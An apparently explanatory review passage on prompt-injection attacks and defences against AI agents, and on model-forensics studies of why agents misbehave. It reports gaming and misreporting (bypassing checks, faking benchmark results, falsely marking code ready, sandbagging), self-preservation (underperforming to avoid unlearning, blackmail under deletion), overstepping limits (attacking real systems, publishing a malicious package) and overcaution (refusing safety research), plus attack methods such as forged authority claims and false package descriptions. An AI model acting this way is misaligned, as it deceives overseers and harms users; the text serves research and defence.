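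To test this, the researchers had a language model take a correct answer to each task and propose similar answers that were wrong or harmful, along with instructions meant to produce them. People helped check that these answers were wrong or harmful. Each system faced three attacks per task, and the researchers excluded errors that it also made without an attack. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, attacks aimed at a nearby wrong answer succeeded more often than standard attacks against all seven models, by 9 to 36 percentage points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist injections, 3.2% of standard attacks succeeded, compared with 36.7% of those aimed at a nearby wrong answer. A low score on the usual tests may therefore show only that a model rejects instructions unrelated to its task.

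An attacker can also claim permission that the user never gave. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, made 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, the first version said that company policy had authorised the user's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two classifiers that read only the email could barely tell such versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

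The researchers then gave the emails to agents whose users had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply in 54% of cases when the email claimed authority and 50% when it did not. A version trained to resist injections replied more often, in 88% and 85% of cases. The false claim made little difference, so these agents' main fault was failing to notice that the user hadn't asked for a reply. But such claims are more dangerous when an attacker can revise them. An automated attacker that kept adjusting the apparent circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of fixed attacks.

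### Tracing the evidence behind a decision

An agent can't carry out some requests without letting outside content decide something. Sequeira and colleagues leave requests like "pay the bill" when there are several invoices out of their system's scope. All 320 cases in AgentLure, a benchmark by Weng and colleagues, involve requests of this kind. The cases combine ten tasks in each of four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack) with eight types of attack. One type supplies the attacker's value for a missing detail. Another invents a condition that leads the agent to take the wrong action, and a third hides misleading instructions in a handover from another agent.

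Their defence, ARGUS, checks whether sound evidence supports each action:

1. It extracts limits on the type and scope of the task from the user's request, leaving open the details that the agent has to look up.
2. It keeps a graph of what the agent read, what led it to read each item, and what it did next.
3. When new text arrives, a language model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A phrase such as "per compliance policy" counts as benign only if the agent has already retrieved a policy that supports it.
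4. Before any action that changes something, ARGUS traces each detail back to the passages it came from. If one of them is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone support the same detail.
5. It checks the whole action against the limits from the first step. If any check fails, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint, such as to verify the payee and try again.

ARGUS blocks the extra transfer for a "service charge" in the poisoned electricity bill because nothing the agent has read supports it. The agent can still pay the bill.

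ARGUS reduced attack success on AgentLure from 28.8% to 3.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell, from 92.5% to 87.5%. MELON, which replays the agent without the request, reduced attack success further, to 1.6%, but the agent then completed only 65% of tasks without an attack and 11% under attack. When ARGUS did not label the passages, 25% of attacks succeeded, so most of its protection depends on a language model's judgement of which claims have support.

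Weng and colleagues also had the people who built the benchmark rewrite their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS and of how it had blocked each one. The attacks' success rate rose to 5.9%. It rose most for attacks through handovers, from 2.5% to 15%, probably because a handover normally contains claims about what the user wants. Each case got only one final rewrite, so this is a much milder test than the 200 attempts per case used to test AttriGuard.

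In one of the rewritten attacks that succeeded, the invoice itself was forged. The attacker's account was the only one in the evidence, so the evidence fully supported the payment. Weng and colleagues concede that ARGUS can check whether an action follows from a document but not whether the document is authentic.

### False facts with no instruction

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies false claims in a setting where nobody has to forge anything. A user asks a coding agent to add one software package, and the agent finds two candidates, connreef and poolwarden. Connreef was updated fourteen months more recently and has 69 times as many weekly downloads. The agent installs poolwarden, whose description, written by its own publisher, falsely says that it is the successor to connreef and that connreef's developers have frozen their package.

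In the main test, this kind of claim succeeded in all 72 cases. Across thirteen other agents, it succeeded in 51% of decisions, from none to almost all depending on the model. The agents reasoned sensibly from what they believed, and as far as the researchers could tell, they weren't making excuses for a choice they had already made. When a tool required both a package name and a reason, the reason never named a different package.

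*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes the same difficulty with false statements saved in an agent's memory. A scanner can look for an order to ignore previous instructions, but an ordinary sentence whose only fault is a wrong number gives it nothing to look for.

Models may also respond more to whether something looks like evidence than to whether it is true. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), three Claude models committed to acting on 40.3% of panels of real market indicators, the same share of entirely fabricated panels, and 1.4% of cases with no panel. The test covered only 24 events, so the true difference between real and fabricated panels could be about 11 percentage points either way, but the effect of having a panel at all is much clearer.

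### Instruction, data flow and judgment integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to define what it would mean for an agent to carry out its user's intent faithfully while reading untrusted content. They propose three properties:

- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. This includes actions the user has delegated, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe.
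- **Data flow integrity:** data goes only where it is allowed to go, so a password from a settings file can't end up in an outgoing email.
- **Judgment integrity:** untrusted content can't distort the agent's decisions through material that has no bearing on the right answer.

A fourth property, tool integrity, requires that the tools themselves do only what they advertise.

Judgment integrity has a formal definition. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the data the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. An attacker adds some content δ to the data. If δ doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give, then the agent's decision must not change either:

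*J*(*q*, *d* with δ added) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

For example, an agent reviewing a scientific paper shouldn't give it a better score because someone added a sentence saying leading experts admire it.

Qu and colleagues consider this the hardest of the properties to enforce. Tool calls and their details are structured objects, which a program can check against rules or keep apart from untrusted text. They credit CaMeL, a system that plans its tool calls from the user's request alone and tracks where data goes, with fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity. This approach is limited when an agent's next step depends on what it reads, because the agent can then plan little in advance. Judgment can't be kept apart from the data, because the data is the evidence. A review agent, for example, has to read the paper it is judging, which exposes it to any flattery in the text.

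Let δ be the plumber's email with the new bank details. If it is forged, the plumber's real account hasn't changed, so δ has no bearing on the right answer and the agent must still pay the old account. If it is honest, the agent should pay the new one. But the text could be the same in both cases, and *J* depends only on the text, so no agent, however well it reasons, can choose the right account in both. Even stopping to check, which is sensible, would break the equation if the email were forged, because without the email the agent would have paid without checking.

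One could instead define a correct reasoner as seeing only what the agent sees. The email would then be relevant whether or not it was genuine, and paying the fraudster wouldn't violate judgment integrity. This definition is fairer to the agent, but it no longer protects the user's money.

### What a perfect checker would need to know

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, approach the problem by asking what information a checker would need. They define five ideal functions, which they call oracles, and leave open how anyone might build them. Applied to the plumber's payment, the functions would have to work out the following:

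| Function | What it works out | The plumber's payment |
|---|---|---|
| *H*ₚ | The objective of the user's request | Pay the plumber |
| *H*ₜᵣ | Whether the steps so far serve that objective | Yes |
| *H*ₐ | Whether this action serves it | Only if the plumber owns the new account |
| *I* | Which inputs acted as instructions | The request, and perhaps the email |
| *L* | Where each input came from | The plumber, or someone using the plumber's mailbox |

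They use these functions to define four properties. Task alignment means that the objective is permissible and the agent's steps so far serve it. Action alignment means that the next action serves that objective. Source authorization requires instructions to come from authenticated sources, and data isolation keeps information within permitted boundaries. The last two closely resemble Qu and colleagues' instruction and data flow integrity. Qu and colleagues criticise the lack of a separate property for judgment.

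Source authorization makes an exception for instructions from unauthenticated sources if the resulting action serves the user's objective (*H*ₐ = 1). This lets an agent follow a recipe's instruction to bake something at 350°F. But the formal definition of a secure action already requires *H*ₐ = 1, so any action that passes the other tests also qualifies for the exception, and source authorization never blocks anything by itself. This conflicts with one of Siu and colleagues' examples, in which a recipe page contains an instruction about which of the user's payment cards to use. They call following it a violation, but their formula would allow it because the action serves the user's objective.

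Almost everything therefore depends on *H*ₐ. Its inputs are the action, the steps so far and the objective, and all three can be identical for an honest email and a forged one. To be correct in both cases, it would also need information about who owns the account. Perfect source attribution would help if *L* could identify the person who typed the email, but a mail system normally records only the sending account.

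### A fact that isn't in the inbox

Suppose an investigator has the request, both emails, the chain of thought, the model's internal activity, and as many replays as they like. If the honest and forged emails contain the same text and arrive with the same details, this evidence will be the same in both cases, apart from chance variation. It may show that the agent overlooked a date or suspected fraud, but it can't show whether the plumber changed banks, because that is a fact about the plumber, not the agent.

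Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue more generally that an attacker can always supply a claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true, such as a line in a refund request saying that "this request has been approved by the department head". An agent that accepts such claims will sometimes obey a liar, and one that rejects them will refuse some refunds that the department head did approve. They present the argument as informal, and it applies to an agent that has to decide on the evidence it already has. Some forgeries contain clues that a careful agent could spot, such as a slightly altered address. When there are no clues, the agent or the investigator needs evidence from another source.

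### Provenance, authentication and a second source

One possible source of such evidence is provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from. It would show that the new account number came from an email rather than the bank's list of saved payees, but it would show the same for the honest email.

Louck and colleagues suggest also checking whether a source is entitled to make a claim, which they call standing. A publisher has standing to describe its own package, but not to announce that somebody else's is frozen. Software can check this without knowing whether the claim is true, because the package catalogue records who published each entry. When this check was used to decide which entries needed intervention, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and interfered with none of 348 honest choices. When each description was only labelled as its publisher's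 own words, the agent repeated the label but still treated the claim as true in all 72 cases.

Checking a publisher's standing doesn't catch lies that publishers tell about themselves, and the plumber's email is an example of this problem. The plumber is the right person to announce a change to the plumber's bank account, so a fraudster who controls the plumber's mailbox appears to have the same standing.

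Sender authentication would catch a fraudster writing from a lookalike address but not one writing from the plumber's real mailbox, which is a known form of fraud. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales on invoice fraud that combines compromised supplier correspondence with altered payment instructions. Authentication can even make a false claim more convincing. Louck and colleagues added a valid digital signature to the misleading package entry. The signature proved only who had published the package, not whether the publisher's claim about a competitor was true. The attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of its replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

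A second source can test the claim itself, but the agent has to look for one and weigh it properly. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built miniature versions of the internet with thousands of invented articles, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though several independent articles supported the truth and the agent could use up to 100 rounds of tool calls. Agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer agents may do better.

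The second source may also be false. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent checking invoices for fraud should report bank details that don't match the supplier's records. The attacker adds a note that explains the mismatches as leftovers from a change of banking system, so that the agent will dismiss them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that attackers can also fake the result of a check, so that an agent believes it has already verified something. Asking the user for approval didn't prevent the attack, because the explanation the user saw was based on the same false result.

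A second source is therefore useful only if the attacker doesn't control it. For the plumber's invoice, a letter attached to the suspicious email or a call to a phone number given in it adds little. A call to a number from an old invoice is much better evidence, because to fake it the fraudster would have to control the plumber's phone as well as the mailbox. Even then, the plumber can only confirm whose account it is, and only the user can confirm that they still want to pay the invoice.

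## Experiments on motive, and what agents say about their reasons

An investigator can call the plumber to find out whose account received the money. But whether the payment was a mistake or misalignment depends on whether the agent suspected fraud and paid anyway. To find that out, the investigator has to read the agent's reasoning, ask it questions and experiment on it. In 2026 researchers began to develop these methods under the name model forensics.

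### Reading first, then experimenting

*Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a two-step procedure. Investigators read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted as it did, then test each one by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. The filters described earlier use replay to find the input that led to an action. Here investigators use it to test a suspected reason for the action, so the change should remove that reason and leave everything else unchanged.

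Such a clean change is hard to make. Aditya and Gerson rarely managed it on the first attempt. They would read the new runs and find that the model had interpreted the edit differently than they had intended. They also recommend using several unrelated methods. Nobody knows the model's true motive, so the best substitute for a known answer is agreement between methods that could fail in different ways.

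### The funding email

In Aditya and Gerson's most detailed study, a user asks Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. Among the company's files, the model finds a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses the product to track an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed concerns about this in the email in 65% of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, so the surveillance material triggered the disclosures.

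Kimi's reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, the investors' interests, and the fact that no human was likely to check the email. The researchers changed these things one at a time and then together:

| Change | Runs in which Kimi disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| The review says investors face no risk | 54% |
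| The review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The prompt says disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| The company operates in Sweden, not Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | about 3% |

The ethical content had the largest effect of any single factor, but more than half of the disclosures still occurred without it. Kimi seems to have had several reasons, any of which could be enough, like the charity donor in Ward and colleagues' example. This also explains why moving the company to Sweden made little difference at first, but cut disclosure from 19% to 3% once the researchers had removed the other main reasons, including a cue that the company was misleading investors. An investigator who changed only the country would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

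The recipient mattered even more. With the surveillance material unchanged, Kimi disclosed in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a possible buyer, but only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that Kimi was partly trying to protect people who might lose money, since a model moved only by the ethics of surveillance would have told the regulator more often. This inference is plausible but not certain, because changing the recipient also changes what belongs in the email. A human rights disclosure fits less naturally in a note to a landlord, whatever the writer's motives.

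The researchers then required Kimi to justify each edit in an audit note. Its notes cited investor protection in 100% of the disclosing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Ethics was cited least, even though removing it had the largest effect. But when the researchers made Kimi rank its five main motives, it usually put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments. The ranking forced Kimi to choose among respectable reasons, whereas the notes let it endorse them all.

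### Laziness, and a search for concealment

A model may take a shortcut because it misunderstood the task or because it didn't want to do the work. *Model Incrimination* examines this with Kimi K2 Thinking. The user asks it to add a small file to a code library and to install a script that checks the code for type errors (places where the code uses the wrong kind of data) before accepting any change. The library already contains many such errors, so the script blocks the model's change. Kimi can fix the errors or bypass the script, and it bypassed the script in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, it remarked on how much work the fixes would be.

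The researchers tested whether Kimi was taking shortcuts to avoid effort. If it was, it should take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If Kimi instead believed it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes recommend this when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. Together, these results show that the shortcuts were deliberate.

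Taking the shortcut would count as misalignment only if Kimi knew that the user would object. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew it had done wrong would try to hide it, so they let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. *Model Incrimination* treats this as weak evidence of innocence, because Kimi may have found the question confusing, suspected a test, or known it had done wrong but been unwilling to cover it up.

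A later investigation, *why do models task game*, used the same sort of test and found concealment in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Its version of the task explicitly told the model to fix the errors. After cheating, the model almost always chose the review that would miss the problem, and after an honest run it always chose the thorough one. When asked whether the task was fully complete and correct, in 92% of cases it noted in its reasoning that it was not, but it admitted this to the user in only 33%. This makes Kimi's clean result somewhat more informative, since the test can evidently detect concealment in at least one model.

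In two runs from the same investigation, DeepSeek v4 Pro did the same wrong thing for different reasons. It had to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. It was to mark the code ready if it succeeded and undo its changes if it failed. It also learned that the automatic test of speed and appearance was temporarily off.

In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the charts' colours. It had already undone similar changes twice, so it knew they were illegitimate, but it noted that no test would catch the problem and marked the code ready. When the researchers restarted it from just before this decision with a notice that the test was back on, the cheating disappeared. A similar notice that the test was still off had little effect, so the first notice did more than remind the model of the rules.

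In the other run, the timing tool gave erratic readings, none of them below 150. DeepSeek added up some rough estimates, got 149, and marked the code ready. This time, a notice that the test was back on did not make the model less likely to do this. It marked the code ready in 55 of 57 reruns with the notice, compared with 73 of 96 without it, and typically reasoned that it would try again if the test failed.

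The first run looks like misalignment as defined here, because the model knew the rule and broke it when it expected to escape notice. The second looks more like a mistake, though hardly an innocent one, since the model's estimates happened to give the answer it needed. Both runs ended with code falsely marked as ready. The two runs don't show how common each kind of failure is, and the deliberate cheating with the colours occurred in only 2 of 77 ordinary runs.

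### When the model misread its input

Some alarming behaviour stops looking like a sign of bad motives once investigators learn what the model thought it was reading. Claude Opus 4.5, as described earlier, invented search results because it took planted defamatory material for a prompt injection. Models in the same family also refused to help with some kinds of safety research, which could look like an AI protecting its own interests. Anthropic investigated similar refusals in Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have interpreted the requests as attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

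Researchers could test DeepSeek R1's motive more directly. They told it that they wanted to determine whether it could be deployed, and gave it an arithmetic test with documentation saying that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. R1 can score near 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, which raises the suspicion that it was protecting itself.

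R1's reasoning suggested something else. The model kept returning to the sentence about deployment and putting it together with the rule about scores. If the user wanted a deployable model, and only models scoring 50% or less were deployable, then the user must want a low score. Gerson and Aditya, the same two researchers writing in a companion post on how to design such tests, made two changes to remove this misreading without telling R1 to do its best:

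- They deleted the sentence about deployment, padded the documentation with neutral text, and marked the rule about scores as a note for developers that models should ignore.
- They moved the rule into a log of past edits, with a note that it still applied but that developers had removed it so that models wouldn't see it during the test.

Low scores fell to 6.5% with the first change and 4.2% with the second. R1 still scored 50% or less in about 1% of runs when the researchers reversed the rule so that it would be penalized for scoring badly, so the two changes left few low scores to explain. The second change is more convincing because the first could work as an instruction to disregard the rule, whereas the second kept the same threat and changed only what the user seemed to want.

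### The dispute over o3

The researchers also tried both changes on OpenAI's o3, and its rate of low scores fell from 31.6% to zero. They wrote that confusion about the instructions fully explained the behaviour of both models. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* had studied o3 earlier, and one of its co-authors objected in the comments that those experiments had already shown that confusion was not a sufficient explanation.

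The critic relied mainly on tests that varied what would happen to a model if it scored high. o3 underperformed when a high score would lead to the loss of its deployment or abilities, but not when the consequence was unrelated, such as an update to a spreadsheet or a change in European regulation. o3 also needed a lot of explicit instruction to stop underperforming. When o3 graded transcripts of its own behaviour, its assessment was that nobody would believe the model had merely been confused.

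One of the post's authors replied that each finding was compatible with confusion. More explicit instructions would help a confused model as well as a scheming one. When o3 grades a transcript, its judgment may not reflect the reasoning of the o3 that produced it. As for the consequences, the prompt had opened by saying that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and only a rule about deployment would clash with that sentence and confuse the model. The author said that removing the sentence and varying the consequences again could settle this point.

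The critic had data from seven versions of the prompt, and the unrelated consequences never led to statistically significant underperformance in any of them. The original consequence still lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points with a minimal prompt that did not mention deployment, and by 9.9 points with a prompt that mentioned only testing its capabilities. The author accepted that these results answered the objection, and had already expressed regret for the sentence claiming a full explanation.

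They still disagreed about what the two clarifying changes had shown. The critic argued that some combination of edits will almost always make a bad behaviour go away, so investigators who take this as evidence of confusion will keep excusing models that aren't confused. The author answered that the edits targeted one specific misreading, and that the team had developed them on R1 and then applied them unchanged to o3.

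The critic has the stronger argument on whether the confusing sentence fully explains o3's underperformance. If o3 underperforms when its own deployment or abilities are at stake, even without that sentence, the sentence can't be the whole explanation. But the critic claimed only that some of the underperformance came from avoiding those consequences, and the evidence doesn't establish how much. The researchers also had less evidence about o3 than about R1, because they couldn't read o3's full chain of thought. The post's explanation of R1 is not affected, though the researchers agreed that the critic's tests were worth running on R1 too.

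### Clearer instructions or stronger incentives

Studies of single incidents don't show how often confusion is to blame. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises a statistical study of this question. The researchers built 11 test environments in which a model could do something its operators would not want, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting it. They switched 12 features of these environments on and off at random, in over 600,000 runs with 23 models.

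They classed six of the features as strategic, meaning that they changed what a model pursuing its own goals could gain or lose. These included a conflict between the model's goals and the operators', a threat to shut the model down, and human monitoring. The other six were non-strategic, and included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of. If clearer instructions stop the bad behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for it, whereas behaviour that rises and falls with the incentives points towards misalignment.

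Each group accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour, though the strategic share ranged from about 30% to 70% between models. Unwanted behaviour was about 1.5 times as common when the model was given an explicit goal or when the prompt implied that the humans had different aims. Instructions to avoid misaligned actions and to consult humans also had large effects.

The even split depends partly on the study's design, since UK AISI could have chosen a different dozen features and obtained a different ratio. The effects of individual features are more informative, but they also need interpretation. If a conflict of goals makes a model delete messages, the model might be pursuing its goal against the operators, or the conflict might have drawn its attention to the delete command. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that such behaviour is always confusion or always scheming.

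### Reasons given afterwards

The easiest way to find out why an agent acted is to ask it. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2 Thinking about its actions after a guessing game. The model had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and the feedback of "higher" or "lower" was wrong 30% of the time. The game's code revealed which file contained the number, and Kimi opened that file in about 77% of runs.

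When the researchers asked Kimi afterwards whether reading the file had been a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never did when they asked about the same conduct in the third person. They conclude that Kimi was partly rationalising. (Claude Mythos 5 showed a comparable split in a 2026 incident, often judging its own kind of attack harmful when asked separately.) Gerson and Aditya themselves criticise the game as unrealistic because it looks like a puzzle in which the exposed file is meant to be found. This doesn't explain the difference in Kimi's answers, because Kimi should then have called reading the file legitimate in the third person too.

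Kimi's answers also left out how its reasoning had begun, which affected whether it cheated. It cheated more often in runs that began with thoughts about the rules and the grading than in runs that went straight to the mathematics. When the researchers restarted the model from one of two typical opening paragraphs, it cheated in 65% of runs after one and 38% after the other. The opening is largely a matter of chance, and a model asked for its reasons is unlikely to mention it.

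### Reasons given beforehand

The chain of thought comes before the action, so it is less open to this kind of hindsight, but a reason given there may not have influenced what followed. Researchers can check by resampling. They delete the sentence that gives the reason, have the model continue without it, and reject any continuation that makes the same point again.

In one such test, R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made an evaluation too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed what the copy had done in 46.9% of runs, often reasoning that the two copies were the same model and should act consistently. When the note came from a human whistleblower instead, concealment fell to 7.4%. When Aditya and Gerson kept the original note but repeatedly removed sentences about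 the earlier copy from R1's reasoning, the rate was 33%. The stated reason therefore contributed to the concealment, though it apparently didn't account for all of it.

When DeepSeek v4 Pro seems to state a motive for cheating, the statement may have little effect on whether it cheats. Faced with a programming test that it could pass only by cheating, the model would resolve to be honest and then write something like "But wait, I want to pass." In *why do models task game*, removing five such sentences lowered the cheating rate by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the true effect could be zero. Without the sentence, the model usually reached the same decision another way, such as by rereading how the test awarded points.

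An agent can also mislead without any sign of it in its reasoning. After the dashboard run with the erratic timings, the researchers had DeepSeek repeat its last step 100 times, and in 38 of those attempts it reported benchmark results it had never obtained. Its reasoning contained no plan to do this. DeepSeek mostly noted that it would now update the description. The same investigation found misleading reports across 20 models without any visible plan to deceive. These reports may come from a habit that training rewarded or from an intention that the models don't write down, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

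Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described in October 2026 how a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence for an investigator if the developer has trained the model to produce one.

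### Do explanations predict anything?

Despite these failures, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that what models say about themselves contains useful information. They reasoned that if an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

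The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them (invented figures), explanations would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it appeared in every family of models. Explanations therefore seem to contain a little information that an outsider couldn't supply by finding a plausible story to fit the answer.

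Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men. Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least useful, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

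This study doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because its models had no evident reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues say they don't know how well the result applies to models that are trying to hide something. Their measure is also an average, so it is of little help to someone investigating a single payment. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations, like its actions, can change from one run to the next, so a single explanation should never count as decisive.

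An agent's account is still a good source of hypotheses. If the agent in the plumber example says it paid the new account because the second email replaced the first, the investigator can change the dates or the account number and see whether the payment changes accordingly. A claim that it did not suspect fraud is harder to check. The investigator could show the model the same emails and ask, in the third person, whether anything looks wrong. A model that reliably spots the danger had the knowledge it needed, although it may not have used that knowledge while paying the bill.

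### Apes, actors and the word "motive"

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that much of the research on scheming supports its claims about motives. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, relied on striking anecdotes, and had no agreed idea of what would count as language. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

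They see similar faults in the study of AI. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit. Other studies give a model two conflicting instructions under a menacing cover story. People say a model resists shutdown when it wavers between shutting down and finishing some maths problems, but they wouldn't worry if it wavered between recommending two desserts in a test with the same structure. Hopman and colleagues have since given an example of how much the wording of a scenario can matter. When Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, removing an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut its rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%.

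Summerfield and colleagues also object to words like "pretend" and "willing". They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The gangster's actions on stage reveal little about the actor's own desires and don't predict how the actor will behave elsewhere. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, but they want researchers to use control conditions, state their hypotheses, and report how often a behaviour occurs.

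Much of the work described in this section meets those requests. UK AISI, where Summerfield and his co-authors work, randomised its experimental conditions, and the forensic studies compare each change with a control. On the deeper objection, researchers in model forensics concede that a language model may not have coherent, humanlike motives, so they look only for simple factors that predict behaviour across many situations. A factor that predicts nothing outside one script should not be called a motive, which is close to the point of the comparison with actors.

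By that standard, some proposed motives do better than others. R1's wish to be consistent with its earlier copy also showed up when the copy had tampered with the test for other reasons, such as preventing surveillance. Another DeepSeek model, v3.2, trusted different sources for different reasons in no simple pattern. Aditya and Gerson say they would have little confidence in predicting what it would do with a new combination of source and reason, so they can't yet name a motive for its behavior.

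### Two models that do the same thing

None of these investigations had a known correct answer to check its findings against. Researchers have proposed a test that would provide one. They would build two models that take the same harmful action, one for misaligned reasons and the other by mistake. An investigator who didn't know which was which would write a report on each, and an independent judge would read the reports. The investigator's methods would pass if the reports incriminated the first model and cleared the second.

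The researchers have tried a rough version of this experiment with a payment. A user asks an agent to pay back a friend called Thompson. The first model has a hidden instruction to send money to a different address, spelled "thompsom". The second model does what the user asked, and the researchers edit its record so that the friend's address reads "thompsom" everywhere. Both records now show a payment to the wrong address, but the second model appears to have copied it faithfully from what it read. An investigator could restore the correct spelling and run both models again. The second model should then pay the friend, while the first should still try to send money to the wrong address, unless it realises that someone is checking.

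## Investigations of real incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the organisations involved had to work out why AI agents taking security tests had attacked real companies and people. They had no known answer to check their conclusions against, unlike the researchers who edited Thompson's address, who knew which of their two models they had misled.

### Anthropic's change of view

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents from capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag) from a practice target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked outside systems. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models seem to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they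 regularly wrote in their chains of thought.

Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

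In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, during which it published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 outside machines installed it, and then got into a real company's database. The model generally called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic used four methods to find out whether it sincerely believed this, because a sincere belief would make the attack a mistake rather than misalignment.

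### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic relied mainly on Mythos 5's chain of thought. The model noticed signs that the internet was real but usually explained them away. It wrote that the repository's sign-up checks smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next thought, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, although parts of its plan, such as searching for cryptocurrency, were unlikely to belong to an exercise.

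A model that was bad at recognising real systems could have produced the same reasoning. To check this, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only three results (about 1%) as real, had treated 72% as part of the simulation, and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

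The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap probably overstates its bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original had to raise the matter itself. Unlike the copies, the original had also read the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave it an honest reason to mistake a real website for a good replica, though that reason should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated.

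### Asking follow-up questions

The second method was to stop the transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and sample the model's answers. This showed that Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm as the evidence against it grew. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250, then almost to zero, and was still near zero when the model published the package.

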